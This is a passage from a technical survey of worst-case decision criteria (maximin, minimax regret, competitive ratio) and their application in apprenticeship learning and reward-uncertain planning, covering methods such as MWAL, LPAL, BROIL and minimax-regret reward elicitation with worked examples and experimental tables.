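Kouvelis and Yu (1997), in *Robust Discrete Optimization and Its Applications*, brought the three criteria together for problems of operations and production management. They called the absolute criterion absolute robustness, the deviation criterion robust deviation and the relative criterion relative robustness. In its cost form, relative robustness minimizes the largest relative regret, (f − f*)/f*, where f is the cost of an option in a scenario and f* is the lowest possible cost in that scenario. This fraction equals f/f* − 1, so it ranks options in the same order as the competitive ratio. In ski rental its best value is 0.9, meaning that the skier never pays more than 90% above the optimum. Subtracting 1 does change percentage improvements and approximation guarantees. For example, a method that guarantees at most twice the best competitive ratio could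 leave the skier paying 3.8 times the optimum, compared with 2.8 times for a method that guarantees at most twice the best relative regret.

Kouvelis and Yu give four reasons for planning against the worst case. Forecasts of uncertain quantities are usually wrong, many decisions are made only once, decision makers are averse to risk, and people judge a decision by what actually happened. The first three reasons support all three criteria about equally. For example, a firm that builds one factory cannot rely on good and bad outcomes averaging out, whichever criterion it uses. The fourth reason favours deviation and relative robustness, which use the scenario optimum, because someone who reviews the decision later can work out what the best choice would have been.

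The absolute criterion suits cases where a bad result would be very damaging in itself. Coco and colleagues list competitive situations and one-off risky decisions among its uses. Its weakness is that a scenario in which every option does badly can determine the choice. Kasperski and Zieliński show this with three routes through a small network in *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*. The excesses and ratios below are calculated from the costs.

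| Route | Costs in scenarios 1, 2, 3 | Worst cost | Worst excess | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 16 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 11, 12, 15 | **15** | 10 | 6 |
| C | 6, 2, 16 | 16 | **3** | **2** |
| Lowest cost | 3, 2, 15 | | | |

The absolute criterion selects B because B costs 1 less than C in the third scenario, where every route is expensive, even though B costs 10 more than C in the second. The other two criteria select C. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* cites this weakness of absolute scores as a general reason to divide by the optimum.

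Kasperski and Zieliński also warn that an option with a small worst regret may have a high worst cost. Suppose one route costs anything from 0 to 2 and another always costs 1. Each has a worst regret of 1, but the first can cost twice as much as the second. Someone with a fixed budget should care about the cost itself.

The absolute criterion is often easier to apply when each cost can lie anywhere within its own range. Every route then has the same worst scenario, in which all costs are at the top of their ranges, so one ordinary calculation finds the best route. Under the deviation criterion, the worst scenario differs from route to route, because it puts the costs on that route at the top of their ranges and all other costs at the bottom.

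Later authors have not kept to Kouvelis and Yu's names.

| Criterion | Kouvelis and Yu | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute robustness | Maximin, minmax, absolute minmax |
| Deviation | Robust deviation | Minmax regret, absolute regret, Savage criterion, maximum opportunity loss |
| Relative | Relative robustness | Minmax relative regret, competitive ratio |

A criterion's formula is a safer guide than its name, because papers use the same words differently. "Relative" causes the most trouble. Hauser and colleagues use "relative robust" for both criteria that involve the scenario optimum, the difference and the ratio, and most of their paper concerns the difference. Weber uses "relatively robust" only for the ratio. "Absolute" is also ambiguous, since in "absolute regret" it means that the shortfall has not been divided by anything. "Absolute deviation" can mean the absolute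 criterion, but Coco and colleagues use it in their name for a variant based on the difference.

### When the three rules represent the same preferences

The criteria disagree in ski rental because the costs are fixed. In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) considered an observer who sees only an agent's preferences and has to choose numerical values that fit them. They proved that maximin, minimax regret and the competitive ratio can then represent exactly the same sets of preferences.

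Their agent has a fixed set of actions, and there are finitely many scenarios. At any time, the agent's knowledge is the set of scenarios it cannot rule out. For every such set, it ranks all the actions from best to worst, without ties. A criterion represents these preferences if the observer can give each action a number in each scenario so that applying the criterion to those numbers reproduces every ranking. The observer may choose any numbers, including different ones for each criterion.

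In the earlier example, the payoffs in Low and High are (10, 30) for P, (2, 100) for Q and (6, 60) for R. An agent that applies the absolute criterion ranks the options P, R, Q if only Low is possible or if either state is possible, and Q, R, P if only High is possible. If either state is possible, the deviation criterion would rank them Q, R, P. But suppose the observer raises P's payoff in Low from 10 to 100.

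| Option | Numbers in Low, High | Worst number | Worst shortfall | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100, 30 | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Q | 2, 100 | 2 | 98 | 0.02 |
| R | 6, 60 | 6 | 94 | 0.06 |

All three criteria now give the agent's ranking, P, R, Q. They also give the right rankings when only one scenario is possible, because P was already the best option in Low. The change works because it makes the optimum the same in both scenarios, which always makes the criteria agree. The observer can do this for any preferences that maximin represents, by raising the best action's number in each scenario to the same sufficiently high value.

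The reverse direction is simpler. If an agent follows minimax regret, the observer can use the negative of each shortfall as the action's value, and maximin will reproduce the agent's choices. If the agent follows the competitive ratio, the observer can instead use the fraction of the optimum that each action secures. Brafman and Tennenholtz's own proof uses logarithms and exponentials to convert between differences and ratios.

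The equivalence holds only if there are no ties. If two actions tie for best in some scenario, both have zero regret there, so that scenario cannot affect the choice between them under the deviation criterion. Under the absolute criterion, a low payoff in that scenario can make them equal overall, even if one is better in every other scenario.

Despite the theorem, the rules can still disagree once the payoffs are given. If P earns 10 units of money in Low, choosing a different representation cannot change that to 100. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate the disagreement with their own table of four actions and two scenarios, with scenario optima of 70 and 21. The last two columns below follow from their payoffs.

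| Action | Payoffs | Worst payoff | Worst shortfall | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60, 10 | 10 | **11** | 0.48 |
| a2 | 40, 20 | 20 | 30 | **0.57** |
| a3 | 30, 21 | **21** | 40 | 0.43 |
| a4 | 70, 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

Brafman and Tennenholtz use the freedom to choose numbers to defend maximin against Luce and Raiffa's objection that it gives up large possible payoffs for a tiny guaranteed one. They accept that this may make little sense if the payoffs are dollars, but reply that the result is not odd if the numbers are utilities inferred from a maximin agent's own choices. This is a fair point about describing an agent, but it does not help someone who wants advice, because utilities inferred from a person's choices cannot then be used to advise that person on what to choose.

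The theorem also assumes that the menu stays the same. In the earlier example, adding T made the deviation criterion switch from Q to R. Adding T would never make a maximin agent with fixed utilities reverse its ranking of Q and R. An observer who watched the agent choose from different menus might therefore rule out maximin.

The preferences that the three criteria can represent all have two properties. The first, closure under unions, means that an agent who prefers one action to another given one set of possible scenarios, and also given a second set, still prefers it when any scenario in either set is possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was either Swiss or French, and also if he knew it was either Swiss or American. He must then eat it if it could come from any of the three countries. By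 the same reasoning, he may have to eat a bar that could come from Switzerland or any of a dozen other countries. Someone who gave each country equal weight would refuse once there were enough other countries, but these criteria take no account of how many scenarios are bad.

The second property is closure under chains, which requires the agent's dislikes to be consistent. An agent that minds jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in snow, must also mind jogging in warm weather more than walking in snow. Its choices when both kinds of weather are possible show which it minds more. Milnor's axioms could separate the criteria because they start from given payoffs.

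### Axioms for the ratio, and where it fails

Ran El-Yaniv's *Is It Rational to Be Competitive?* characterizes the competitive ratio by a set of axioms and compares it with other criteria for decisions without probabilities. Borodin and El-Yaniv's textbook also covers these axioms, along with characterizations of minimax cost, minimax regret, equal weighting and Hurwicz's index. It applies all five criteria to the leasing problem.

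Axioms that single out the ratio must omit Milnor's column linearity, because charging the same fee for every option in just one scenario can change which option is best by the ratio. The ratio satisfies the corresponding condition for multiplication, so multiplying every payoff in one scenario by the same positive number does not change the choice. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Since log(z*/f) = log z* − log f, the relative criterion is minimax regret applied to the logarithms of the payoffs. In base ten, the worst shortfalls in the original example become 0.52 for P, 0.70 for Q and 0.22 for R, making R the choice.

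The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on how the decision maker compares gains. Going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 50 to 60 under the deviation criterion, and as much as going from 50 to 100 under the relative criterion. Terlizzese (2008), who gave another axiomatization of the ratio under the name "relative minimax", finds its independence of units attractive.

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume positive values, which the ratio needs. If P, Q and R each had to pay 10 in Low, their payoffs there would be 0, −8 and −4, the optimum would be 0, and the ratios would be undefined. With a payment of 12, the payoffs would be −2, −10 and −6, and the optimum would be −2. Dividing each payoff by the optimum would give 1 for P, 5 for Q and 3 for R, so the option that loses most would get the highest ratio. Q would then win with a worst ratio of 1, an apparently perfect result.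 The deviation criterion avoids this problem because the shortfalls in Low remain 0, 8 and 4.

With costs, the ratio can cause trouble even when the optimum is close to zero but not zero. Suppose one route costs between 0.01 and 2 and another always costs 1. The second route has a worst ratio of 100, which occurs when the first costs 0.01, although the second then costs only 0.99 too much. The first route has a worst ratio of only 2, so the ratio strongly favours it. Yet the worst regrets are almost equal, at 1 for the first route and 0.99 for the second, and slightly favour the second.

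The constant b in the definition of a competitive algorithm deals with small optima when costs can grow without limit. If a program requests only pages already in fast memory, the optimum is zero faults, and b allows an algorithm to make a few unnecessary ones. The same allowance would make the ratio useless for ski rental. With b = 9, buying on any of days 1 to 10 never costs more than the optimum plus b, so all ten options would have a competitive ratio of at most 1, and the relative criterion could no longer single out day 10.

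## The demonstrator as benchmark, 2007 to 2021

Regret and the competitive ratio both compare a policy with the scenario optimum, which the agent has to compute and which changes with the menu. An agent that learns by watching a demonstrator can instead use the demonstrator's return as its benchmark. Computer scientists call this apprenticeship learning or imitation learning. The agent knows how its actions affect the world and has recordings of the demonstrator's behavior, but it does not know the reward function.

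In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng modelled the unknown reward function as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as a car's speed or whether it is touching another car. Designers can often list the relevant features even when they cannot say how much each one matters. A policy's expected return is then a sum, with the same weights, of its feature totals, which are the discounted amounts of each feature it collects on average. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's, because such a policy has about the same expected return as the demonstrator whatever the weights are. In 2007 Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the agent therefore also performs about as badly as the demonstrator when the demonstrator performs badly.

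### A game over reward weights

Syed and Schapire look for the largest guaranteed margin over the demonstrator instead of a match:

choose π to maximize the minimum over w of w · μ(π) − w · μ_E.

Here μ(π) is the list of policy π's feature totals, μ_E is the demonstrator's list, and w is a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each w is a reward hypothesis and w · μ_E is the benchmark under it, so this is the baseline criterion with the demonstrator as the reference. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the weights, much as Nature picks the scenario in Wald's theory.

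As under the absolute criterion, the worst-case mixture puts all the weight on one feature, here the one where the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator, so the agent has to check only one number per feature. The best guaranteed margin, v*, is never negative, because the agent could copy the demonstrator and have a margin of zero on every feature. It is positive if some policy has a higher total than the demonstrator on every feature.

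In the token example, either red tokens are worth 1 each or blue tokens are worth 10 each. The returns under these red and blue hypotheses are (10, 30) for P, (2, 100) for Q and (6, 60) for R. Suppose the agent must choose one of these policies after watching one of three demonstrators. Each cell below lists a policy's margin under the red hypothesis, its margin under the blue hypothesis, and the smaller of the two.

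| Demonstrator's returns | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 20) | 3, 10: worst **3** | −5, 80: worst −5 | −1, 40: worst −1 | P |
| (1, 55) | 9, −25: worst −25 | 1, 45: worst 1 | 5, 5: worst **5** | R |
| (1, 70) | 9, −40: worst −40 | 1, 30: worst **1** | 5, −10: worst −10 | Q |

Under both hypotheses, each of the three demonstrators earns less than the policy the agent chooses with that demonstrator as the benchmark, so the agent has no reason to copy it. But whether the agent chooses P, Q or R depends only on which demonstrator is used.

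Only the difference between a subtracted benchmark's values under the two hypotheses matters, so a much worse demonstrator who earned (0, 13) would also lead the agent to choose P. A demonstrator who is relatively good with blue tokens sets a high standard under the blue hypothesis, and the agent then gives up red tokens to meet it. The same happens if the agent can randomize, as Syed and Schapire allow. For the three demonstrators in the table, from top to bottom, the best mixture puts a weight of 100%, 56% and 37% on P and the rest on Q.

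Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). It starts with equal weights on all features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. When the rounds end, the agent follows one of the policies found, chosen at random. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

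They tested MWAL in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features that reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, and another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. In a further test they used no demonstrator and set the benchmark to zero, which gives the absolute criterion.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Feature matching | MWAL |
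|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second, 0 off-roads | Same as demonstrator | Fast, 0.5 collisions, 0 off-roads |
| Bad | Slow, 2.23 collisions, 8.0 off-roads | Same as demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |
| None | | | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |

The road, the features and the algorithm are the same in every row. With a benchmark of zero, the car drives at medium speed and hits nothing. With the fast driver as the benchmark, it drives fast and has a collision every two seconds, because the agent must match the fast driver's speed in case only speed matters.

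### Features of unknown sign

Non-negative weights encode the prior knowledge that more of each feature is never worse. The designers of the driving test knew that collisions were bad and scored that feature accordingly. If they had not known, they could have listed each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Syed and Schapire observe that this duplication forces v* to zero and makes the agent mimic the demonstrator.

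Let m(r) be a policy's margin over the demonstrator under reward function r. Returns are linear in the reward function, so m(−r) = −m(r). If the agent cannot rule out either r or −r, its worst margin is at most −|m(r)|, which is negative unless the agent earns exactly what the demonstrator earns under r. Copying the demonstrator always gives a margin of zero, so zero is the best margin the agent can guarantee. When every feature appears with both signs, the agent must match the demonstrator's total for every feature to guarantee this margin. Matching these totals was Abbeel and Ng's original goal. The agent need not copy each action, since another route that collects the same tokens would do equally well.

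For example, the demonstrator who earned (7, 20) collected 7 red and 2 blue tokens. Policy P collects 10 red and 3 blue, with margins of 3 and 10 over the demonstrator. But if tokens might also be harmful, with red worth −1 or blue worth −10, P's margins under those hypotheses are −3 and −10. P's worst margin then falls from 3 to −10, and imitation becomes the better choice because its margin is always 0.

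When the signs of the rewards are unknown, the absolute criterion leads to inaction, whereas benchmarking against the demonstrator leads to imitation. If a policy's return under r is V, its worst return under r and −r is −|V|, which is highest when V is zero. An agent that maximizes its own worst-case return would therefore avoid all tokens if it could.

One feature of unknown sign is enough to hold v* at zero. Suppose the agent knows that red tokens are good but is unsure about blue ones. It must collect exactly as many blue tokens as the demonstrator to avoid a negative worst margin. Collecting more red tokens does not raise its worst margin, which remains zero because of the blue tokens. A policy that collects more red tokens than the demonstrator therefore ties with one that collects the same number.

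### Linear programming and ties

Ties of this kind turned out to matter in practice. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated rounds of MWAL with one linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. They called the method LPAL. Its unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and B, the guaranteed margin. The program is:

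- maximize B,
- subject to B ≤ the agent's total minus the demonstrator's total, for each feature,
- where the visits x are never negative and the visits to each state equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from other states and from itself.

The feature totals are linear in x, so the whole problem is linear. Dividing x(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of action a in state s. The result is a single policy, whereas MWAL returns a probability distribution over many.

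LPAL was much faster than MWAL. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, it took 589 seconds to reach 95% of the demonstrator's return, while the fastest version of MWAL took 1,470. On a smaller grid with 576 features, LPAL took 1.9 seconds and MWAL 76. In these tests the demonstrator was optimal for the true reward.

In the driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used demonstrators who were each excellent on one feature and mediocre on the other two, then drew the true weights at random 10,000 times. The table gives average returns.

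| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | **9.83** |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | **8.76** |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | **9.74** |

Both methods improve on the demonstrator, but MWAL improves more, although the two have the same theoretical guarantee. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL breaks ties badly when several policies are better than the demonstrator's. Such ties are unavoidable here because the fast demonstrator already earns the maximum of 10 on speed. No policy can have a positive margin on that feature, so v* is zero, and any policy that matches the speed score and does no worse on the other two features is optimal under the criterion. MWAL probably does better because it starts with some weight on every feature, so the policies it mixes tend to be good on all of them.

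Syed and colleagues describe a positive v* as a kind of insurance against bad experts. It protects fully against a driver who is bad at everything. If the demonstrator is excellent at one thing and poor at the rest, v* falls to zero, and any improvement then depends on the algorithm. This was true of the fast driver in the 2007 test, where MWAL halved the collisions although the criterion did not require it to. Even the medium speed in the test without a demonstrator was a matter of luck. The collision and off-road features contribute at most 1/2 per step, and the slowest speed already contributes 1/2, so a slow car that hit nothing would have had the same worst total.

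### One demonstration in a grid

A strict worst case gives full weight to reward functions that the demonstrations plainly contradict. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) raised this objection to LPAL in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* and proposed BROIL, a method that assigns probabilities to reward functions. These probabilities, called the posterior, come from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. A reward function becomes more probable if the demonstrated actions have a higher long-run value under it than the alternative actions do.

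BROIL replaces the worst case with conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over a fixed share of cases, taken from the worst end. At level 0.95, it is the average of the worst 5%. Suppose the red hypothesis has a probability of 90% and the blue one 10%, and the demonstrator earned (1, 55). P's margins are then 9 and −25, and its average margin is 5.6. At level 0.8, CVaR covers the worst 20% of cases, half of which have a margin of −25 and half a margin of 9, so it equals −8. A level of 0 gives the ordinary average, and levels close to 1 approach the strict worst case.

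For a quantity X, such as the margin under a randomly drawn hypothesis, the general formula at level α is

CVaR(X) = the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α),

where E is the average over the hypotheses and the best σ is the value that separates the bad tail from the rest. Brown and colleagues prefer this measure to value at risk, which is the cut-off σ alone. Value at risk ignores how bad the cases beyond the cut-off are, and finding the policy with the best one is computationally intractable in general. The CVaR formula fits into a linear program like LPAL's.

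The full objective is λ times the average of a score plus (1 − λ) times its CVaR. The score is either the policy's return (the absolute criterion) or that return minus the demonstrator's (the baseline criterion). At λ = 1 the same policy is always optimal under both, because subtracting the demonstrator's return changes every policy's average score by the same amount. A fixed benchmark therefore affects the choice only through the CVaR term, which accounts for bad cases.

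The main experiment uses a small grid of red and white cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent knows that there are two kinds of cell but not the reward for entering each. Its single demonstration stays on white cells and heads for the exit. This suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much, and it doesn't show what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out leads through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used CVaR at level 0.95, so each policy's tail score is the average of its 100 lowest values.

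With λ = 0, the absolute version takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right. The demonstrator-relative version avoids red cells completely and starts taking shortcuts only as λ rises.

The agent that is not compared with a demonstrator enters the doubtful cell because, under many of the worst hypotheses for its return, white cells also carry heavy penalties, so a long walk over white is risky too. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes much of this risk, since the demonstrator also walked over white. The remaining risk comes mainly from red cells, which the demonstrator never entered.

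A simplified calculation with two hypotheses and a strict worst case shows the same reversal. Suppose a shortcut crosses 2 white cells and 1 red cell, while a detour and the demonstrator's path each cross 6 white cells.

| Route and score | White costs 4, red costs 5 | White costs 1, red costs 9 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, return | −13 | −11 | **−13** |
| Detour, return | −24 | −6 | −24 |
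| Shortcut, margin over demonstrator | 11 | −5 | −5 |
| Detour, margin over demonstrator | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The agent's choice depends on the length of the demonstrated route as well as the colour of its cells. If the demonstrator had crossed only 4 white cells, the worst margins would be −7 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour, and the agent would enter the red cell even though the demonstrator never did.

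Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, published by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, matches the demonstrator's feature totals while otherwise keeping the agent's behaviour as random as possible. In the grid, it produced an erratic policy that sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL avoided red but was also erratic and did not always finish quickly, because it is designed to match the demonstrator's white total exactly.

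That result has little bearing on the original LPAL. Brown and colleagues did not want to assume prior knowledge of which features were good, so they let LPAL's weights take either sign. The set of hypotheses then contains the reverse of every reward function, and the argument about r and −r applies. They show that the modified program minimizes the largest gap between the agent's feature totals and the demonstrator's. An LPAL agent told that both kinds of cell reduce reward could have accepted any route that avoided red cells and crossed no more white cells than the demonstrator did, if such a route existed.

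BROIL beat both methods on average return and on CVaR, but the test favoured it. Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had used to choose its own policy, and CVaR was part of BROIL's objective. No other policy could have beaten BROIL on its combined score, so only the size of the gap is informative. Comparing BROIL's two versions is more useful for studying the effect of the benchmark, because they share the demonstration, posterior and optimization method and differ only in what they subtract.

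A second test had no demonstrator and used only the absolute version. In it, a factory must decide whether to replace parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very costly, especially for old machines. The policy with the best average never replaces anything. The policy with the best CVaR at level 0.99 always replaces parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes replaces them in the two stages before it. Both tests were deliberately small, but BROIL also solved a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop.

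### BROIL with neural networks

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known rules for how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL. It trains a policy by trial and error, making actions with good results more likely. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and scores the same runs under every reward hypothesis. The update then gives extra weight to hypotheses in the bad tail. With λ = 0.8 and a level of 0.95, a hypothesis in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

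The experiments with demonstrations used a simulated trash-collecting robot, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, and the Atari game Boxing. The agents inferred the reward from a few rankings of the form "this demonstration is better than that one". The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior in the same way but trains the policy on the average reward function.

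| Task and measure | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|
| Trash robot: pieces collected | **8.4 ± 0.5** | 1.6 ± 1.3 |
| Trash robot: steps in forbidden area | **0.1 ± 0.1** | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| Arm: steps at target | **102.0 ± 60.5** | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| Arm: steps in area of unknown value | **1.7 ± 7.2** | 13.5 ± 35.0 |

In the trash task, the preferred demonstrations also included more time in the permitted white area, so the average reward function assigned about the same value to being there as to collecting trash. The hypotheses disagreed about the white area, and many gave it a negative value. PG-BROIL avoided relying on it. In Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5, while none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7.

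These are early results on small problems. The spreads are wide for the arm and for Boxing, where Javed and colleagues trained each method only three times. For the trash robot and Boxing, they reported results for the value of λ that worked best. The result was less clear-cut in a further trash run in their appendix, where the robot spent 2.04 steps in the forbidden area. Another imitation method, trained for 82 times as long, spent only 0.35 steps there but collected about a third as much trash. Training could also become unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained only on CVaR had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

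The experiments also don't settle which benchmark to use. Javed and colleagues derived the training rule for margins over the demonstrator but used the policy's own return in their tests. Their results support hedging against several reward hypotheses, but the evidence for the demonstrator as a benchmark still comes from the small grid.

They also tried another measure of risk, −(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)], which gives bad cases exponentially more weight, and obtained similar results. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for training language models on human preferences. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), where β measures how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. The formula uses each response's own reward without subtracting a demonstrator's,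 so in this report's terms the benchmark is zero.

### Poor demonstrators and unvisited states

In BROIL the demonstrator serves as the benchmark and also provides the evidence about the reward. Javed and colleagues show how the two interact by writing the margin under hypothesis i as a sum over features:

margin under hypothesis i = the sum over features j of w_i[j] × (μ_π[j] − μ_E[j]).

If the agent's total for a feature equals the demonstrator's, that term is zero and uncertainty about the feature's weight cannot hurt the agent. If nearly all the hypotheses give a feature a positive weight, the agent gains by collecting more of it than the demonstrator did. The agent therefore has reason to imitate the demonstrator on features whose weights differ in sign across the hypotheses, and to improve on the demonstrator where the signs match. A weight whose sign is known and one whose sign is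 unknown are the two extremes of this rule.

The rule helps with a poor demonstrator only if the posterior is right. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator usually chooses good actions. For the driver who tries to hit other cars, the posterior would tend to favor rewards that make collisions desirable, and an agent trying to outperform the driver might then cause even more of them. Syed and Schapire avoided this by fixing the signs themselves. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL is not explicitly robust to bad demonstrations, though it can use a posterior from a method that is. The comparisons in PG-BROIL partly remedy the problem, since ranking two poor demonstrations still shows the direction of improvement.

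Recent theory has mostly kept the demonstrator as the benchmark. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) sums the demonstrator's return minus the agent's over K rounds of learning and takes the maximum over a class of reward functions. Dividing this by K gives the worst shortfall of an agent that picks one of its K policies at random. That shortfall is Syed and Schapire's margin with the sign reversed. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) bounds a related regret by two errors, one from learning the reward and one from planning the policy, which roughly correspond to the two players in the original game.

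*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to move past this benchmark. It notes that in earlier formulations of online imitation the best policy is the demonstrator's own, with a loss of zero. To encourage exploration, it adds a term to the loss that depends on the agent's uncertainty, and it measures regret against the best policy for this new loss. It conjectures that this helps the agent outperform the demonstrator, but the result depends on whether the added term directs the agent towards states worth visiting.

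Having only a few demonstrations causes a separate problem, because the agent has to estimate the benchmark from them. Syed and Schapire give a number of recorded runs that is enough for their guarantee. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 95% chance of success, that number is about 8,600 for a result within 1 point on a scale from −10 to 10, even if every other source of error is zero. The bound is cautious, and fewer runs may be enough in practice. A single run can be enough in a grid where neither the demonstrator nor the world behaves randomly, but one drive along a busy road may be unusually lucky or unlucky.

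The recordings may also leave out whole regions. A feature the demonstrator never encountered has a total of zero in the benchmark, so any contact with it counts as a departure. The benchmark is the same whether the demonstrator avoided red cells on purpose or never came near one. The posterior can partly distinguish the two cases, because only detouring around a red cell is evidence that red is bad. But if it remains uncertain whether red is good or bad, the demonstrator-relative agent has a reason to stay away in either case, and it will pass up red cells that are harmless.

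When the agent also has to learn how its actions affect the world, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating the effects from the recordings and assuming that any action the demonstrator rarely took in a given state leads to a "dead state". The agent then has little reason to try such actions. This is safe if the demonstrator's usual actions are safe, but it rules out improvements that require unusual ones.

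Copying a demonstrator's behaviour can become dangerous when conditions change. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) treats the system being controlled as uncertain, but not the reward. Its training loss penalizes the agent for departing from the demonstrator's behaviour and for violating a CVaR limit on risk. Such violations typically occur because the demonstrations come from conditions unlike those the agent will face. The safety limit is separate from the demonstrator, so it can catch failures that a comparison with the demonstrator would miss.

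An agent's margin over a demonstrator never shows how much better the agent could have done. Under both hypotheses, Q beats the demonstrator who earned (1, 70), but it earns only 2 under the red hypothesis, where P would earn 10. The agent has to compare itself with the optimal policy for each hypothesis to detect that loss.

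## The optimal policy as benchmark under reward uncertainty, 2009 to 2026

If the agent can compute the best policy for each reward hypothesis, the deviation criterion measures the loss that a comparison with a demonstrator misses. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2009, apply the criterion when designers cannot state a reward function exactly. People find it hard to quantify how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, and a process may have hundreds of state-action pairs that need rewards. People also tend to confuse a state's own reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states. Regan and Boutilier therefore ask only for limits, for example that a reward lies between 2 and 5. Unlike BROIL, their method assigns no probabilities to the reward functions within those limits.

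### A game against a reward function and its best policy

As in LPAL, a list f of expected discounted visits to each state-action pair represents a policy. The policy's return under reward function r is then r · f, the sum of each reward times its visits. An adversary replies to f with a reward function r from the permitted set and a rival policy g, and the largest regret of f is:

MR(f) = the maximum over r and g of r · g − r · f.

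For any reward function r, the adversary's best choice of g is the optimal policy, so r · g equals the scenario optimum. The agent chooses the f that minimizes the maximum regret, MR(f). If that minimum is δ, no policy can beat the agent's expected return by more than δ under any permitted reward function.

With a short list of reward hypotheses, the agent can minimize its largest regret by finding the optimum for each hypothesis, then solving one linear program that minimizes δ while keeping the shortfall under every hypothesis to at most δ. If each reward instead has its own range, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the permitted set, so the corners could serve as the list. But 50 rewards produce 2^50 corners, or about a quadrillion, which is far too many for this method.

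Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all. Their method starts with few or no pairs (r, g) and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret against the pairs collected so far.
2. Find the pair that causes this policy the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the pair and return to step 1.

In the token example, the returns under the red and blue hypotheses are (10, 30) for P, (2, 100) for Q and (6, 60) for R. Averaging the visits of two policies gives the visits of a policy that randomizes between them, so the agent may also choose mixtures.

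| Round | Pairs collected | Agent's policy | Worst regret against those pairs | Adversary's best reply | Regret it causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | P, chosen arbitrarily | | Blue, with Q | 70 |
| 2 | Blue | Q | 0 | Red, with P | 8 |
| 3 | Blue and red | 10.3% P, 89.7% Q | 7.18 | Either pair | 7.18 |

The method stops in the third round. Without mixtures it would also stop there, with Q and a worst regret of 8.

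The first step is easy because it is an ordinary linear program. The second needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, and its computing time grows quickly with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that lets these variables take fractional values. On random problems, its error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%, but it can miss the most damaging pair and so may understate the regret. Computing the minimax-regret policy is intractable in general, so Kim (2012) proposed another algorithm in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*.

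Planning one step at a time suits the absolute criterion, but Regan and Boutilier warn that it gives the adversary too much power when the score is regret. An adversary who could change the reward function at every step might make red tokens worthless whenever the agent picks up a red one and blue tokens worthless whenever it picks up a blue one, even though no single hypothesis makes both worthless. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) later offered a compromise for problems where both the costs and the effects of actions are uncertain. Their adversary may change the scenario only once every n steps. A larger n keeps the adversary more consistent but requires more computation.

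### Which rewards are worth asking about

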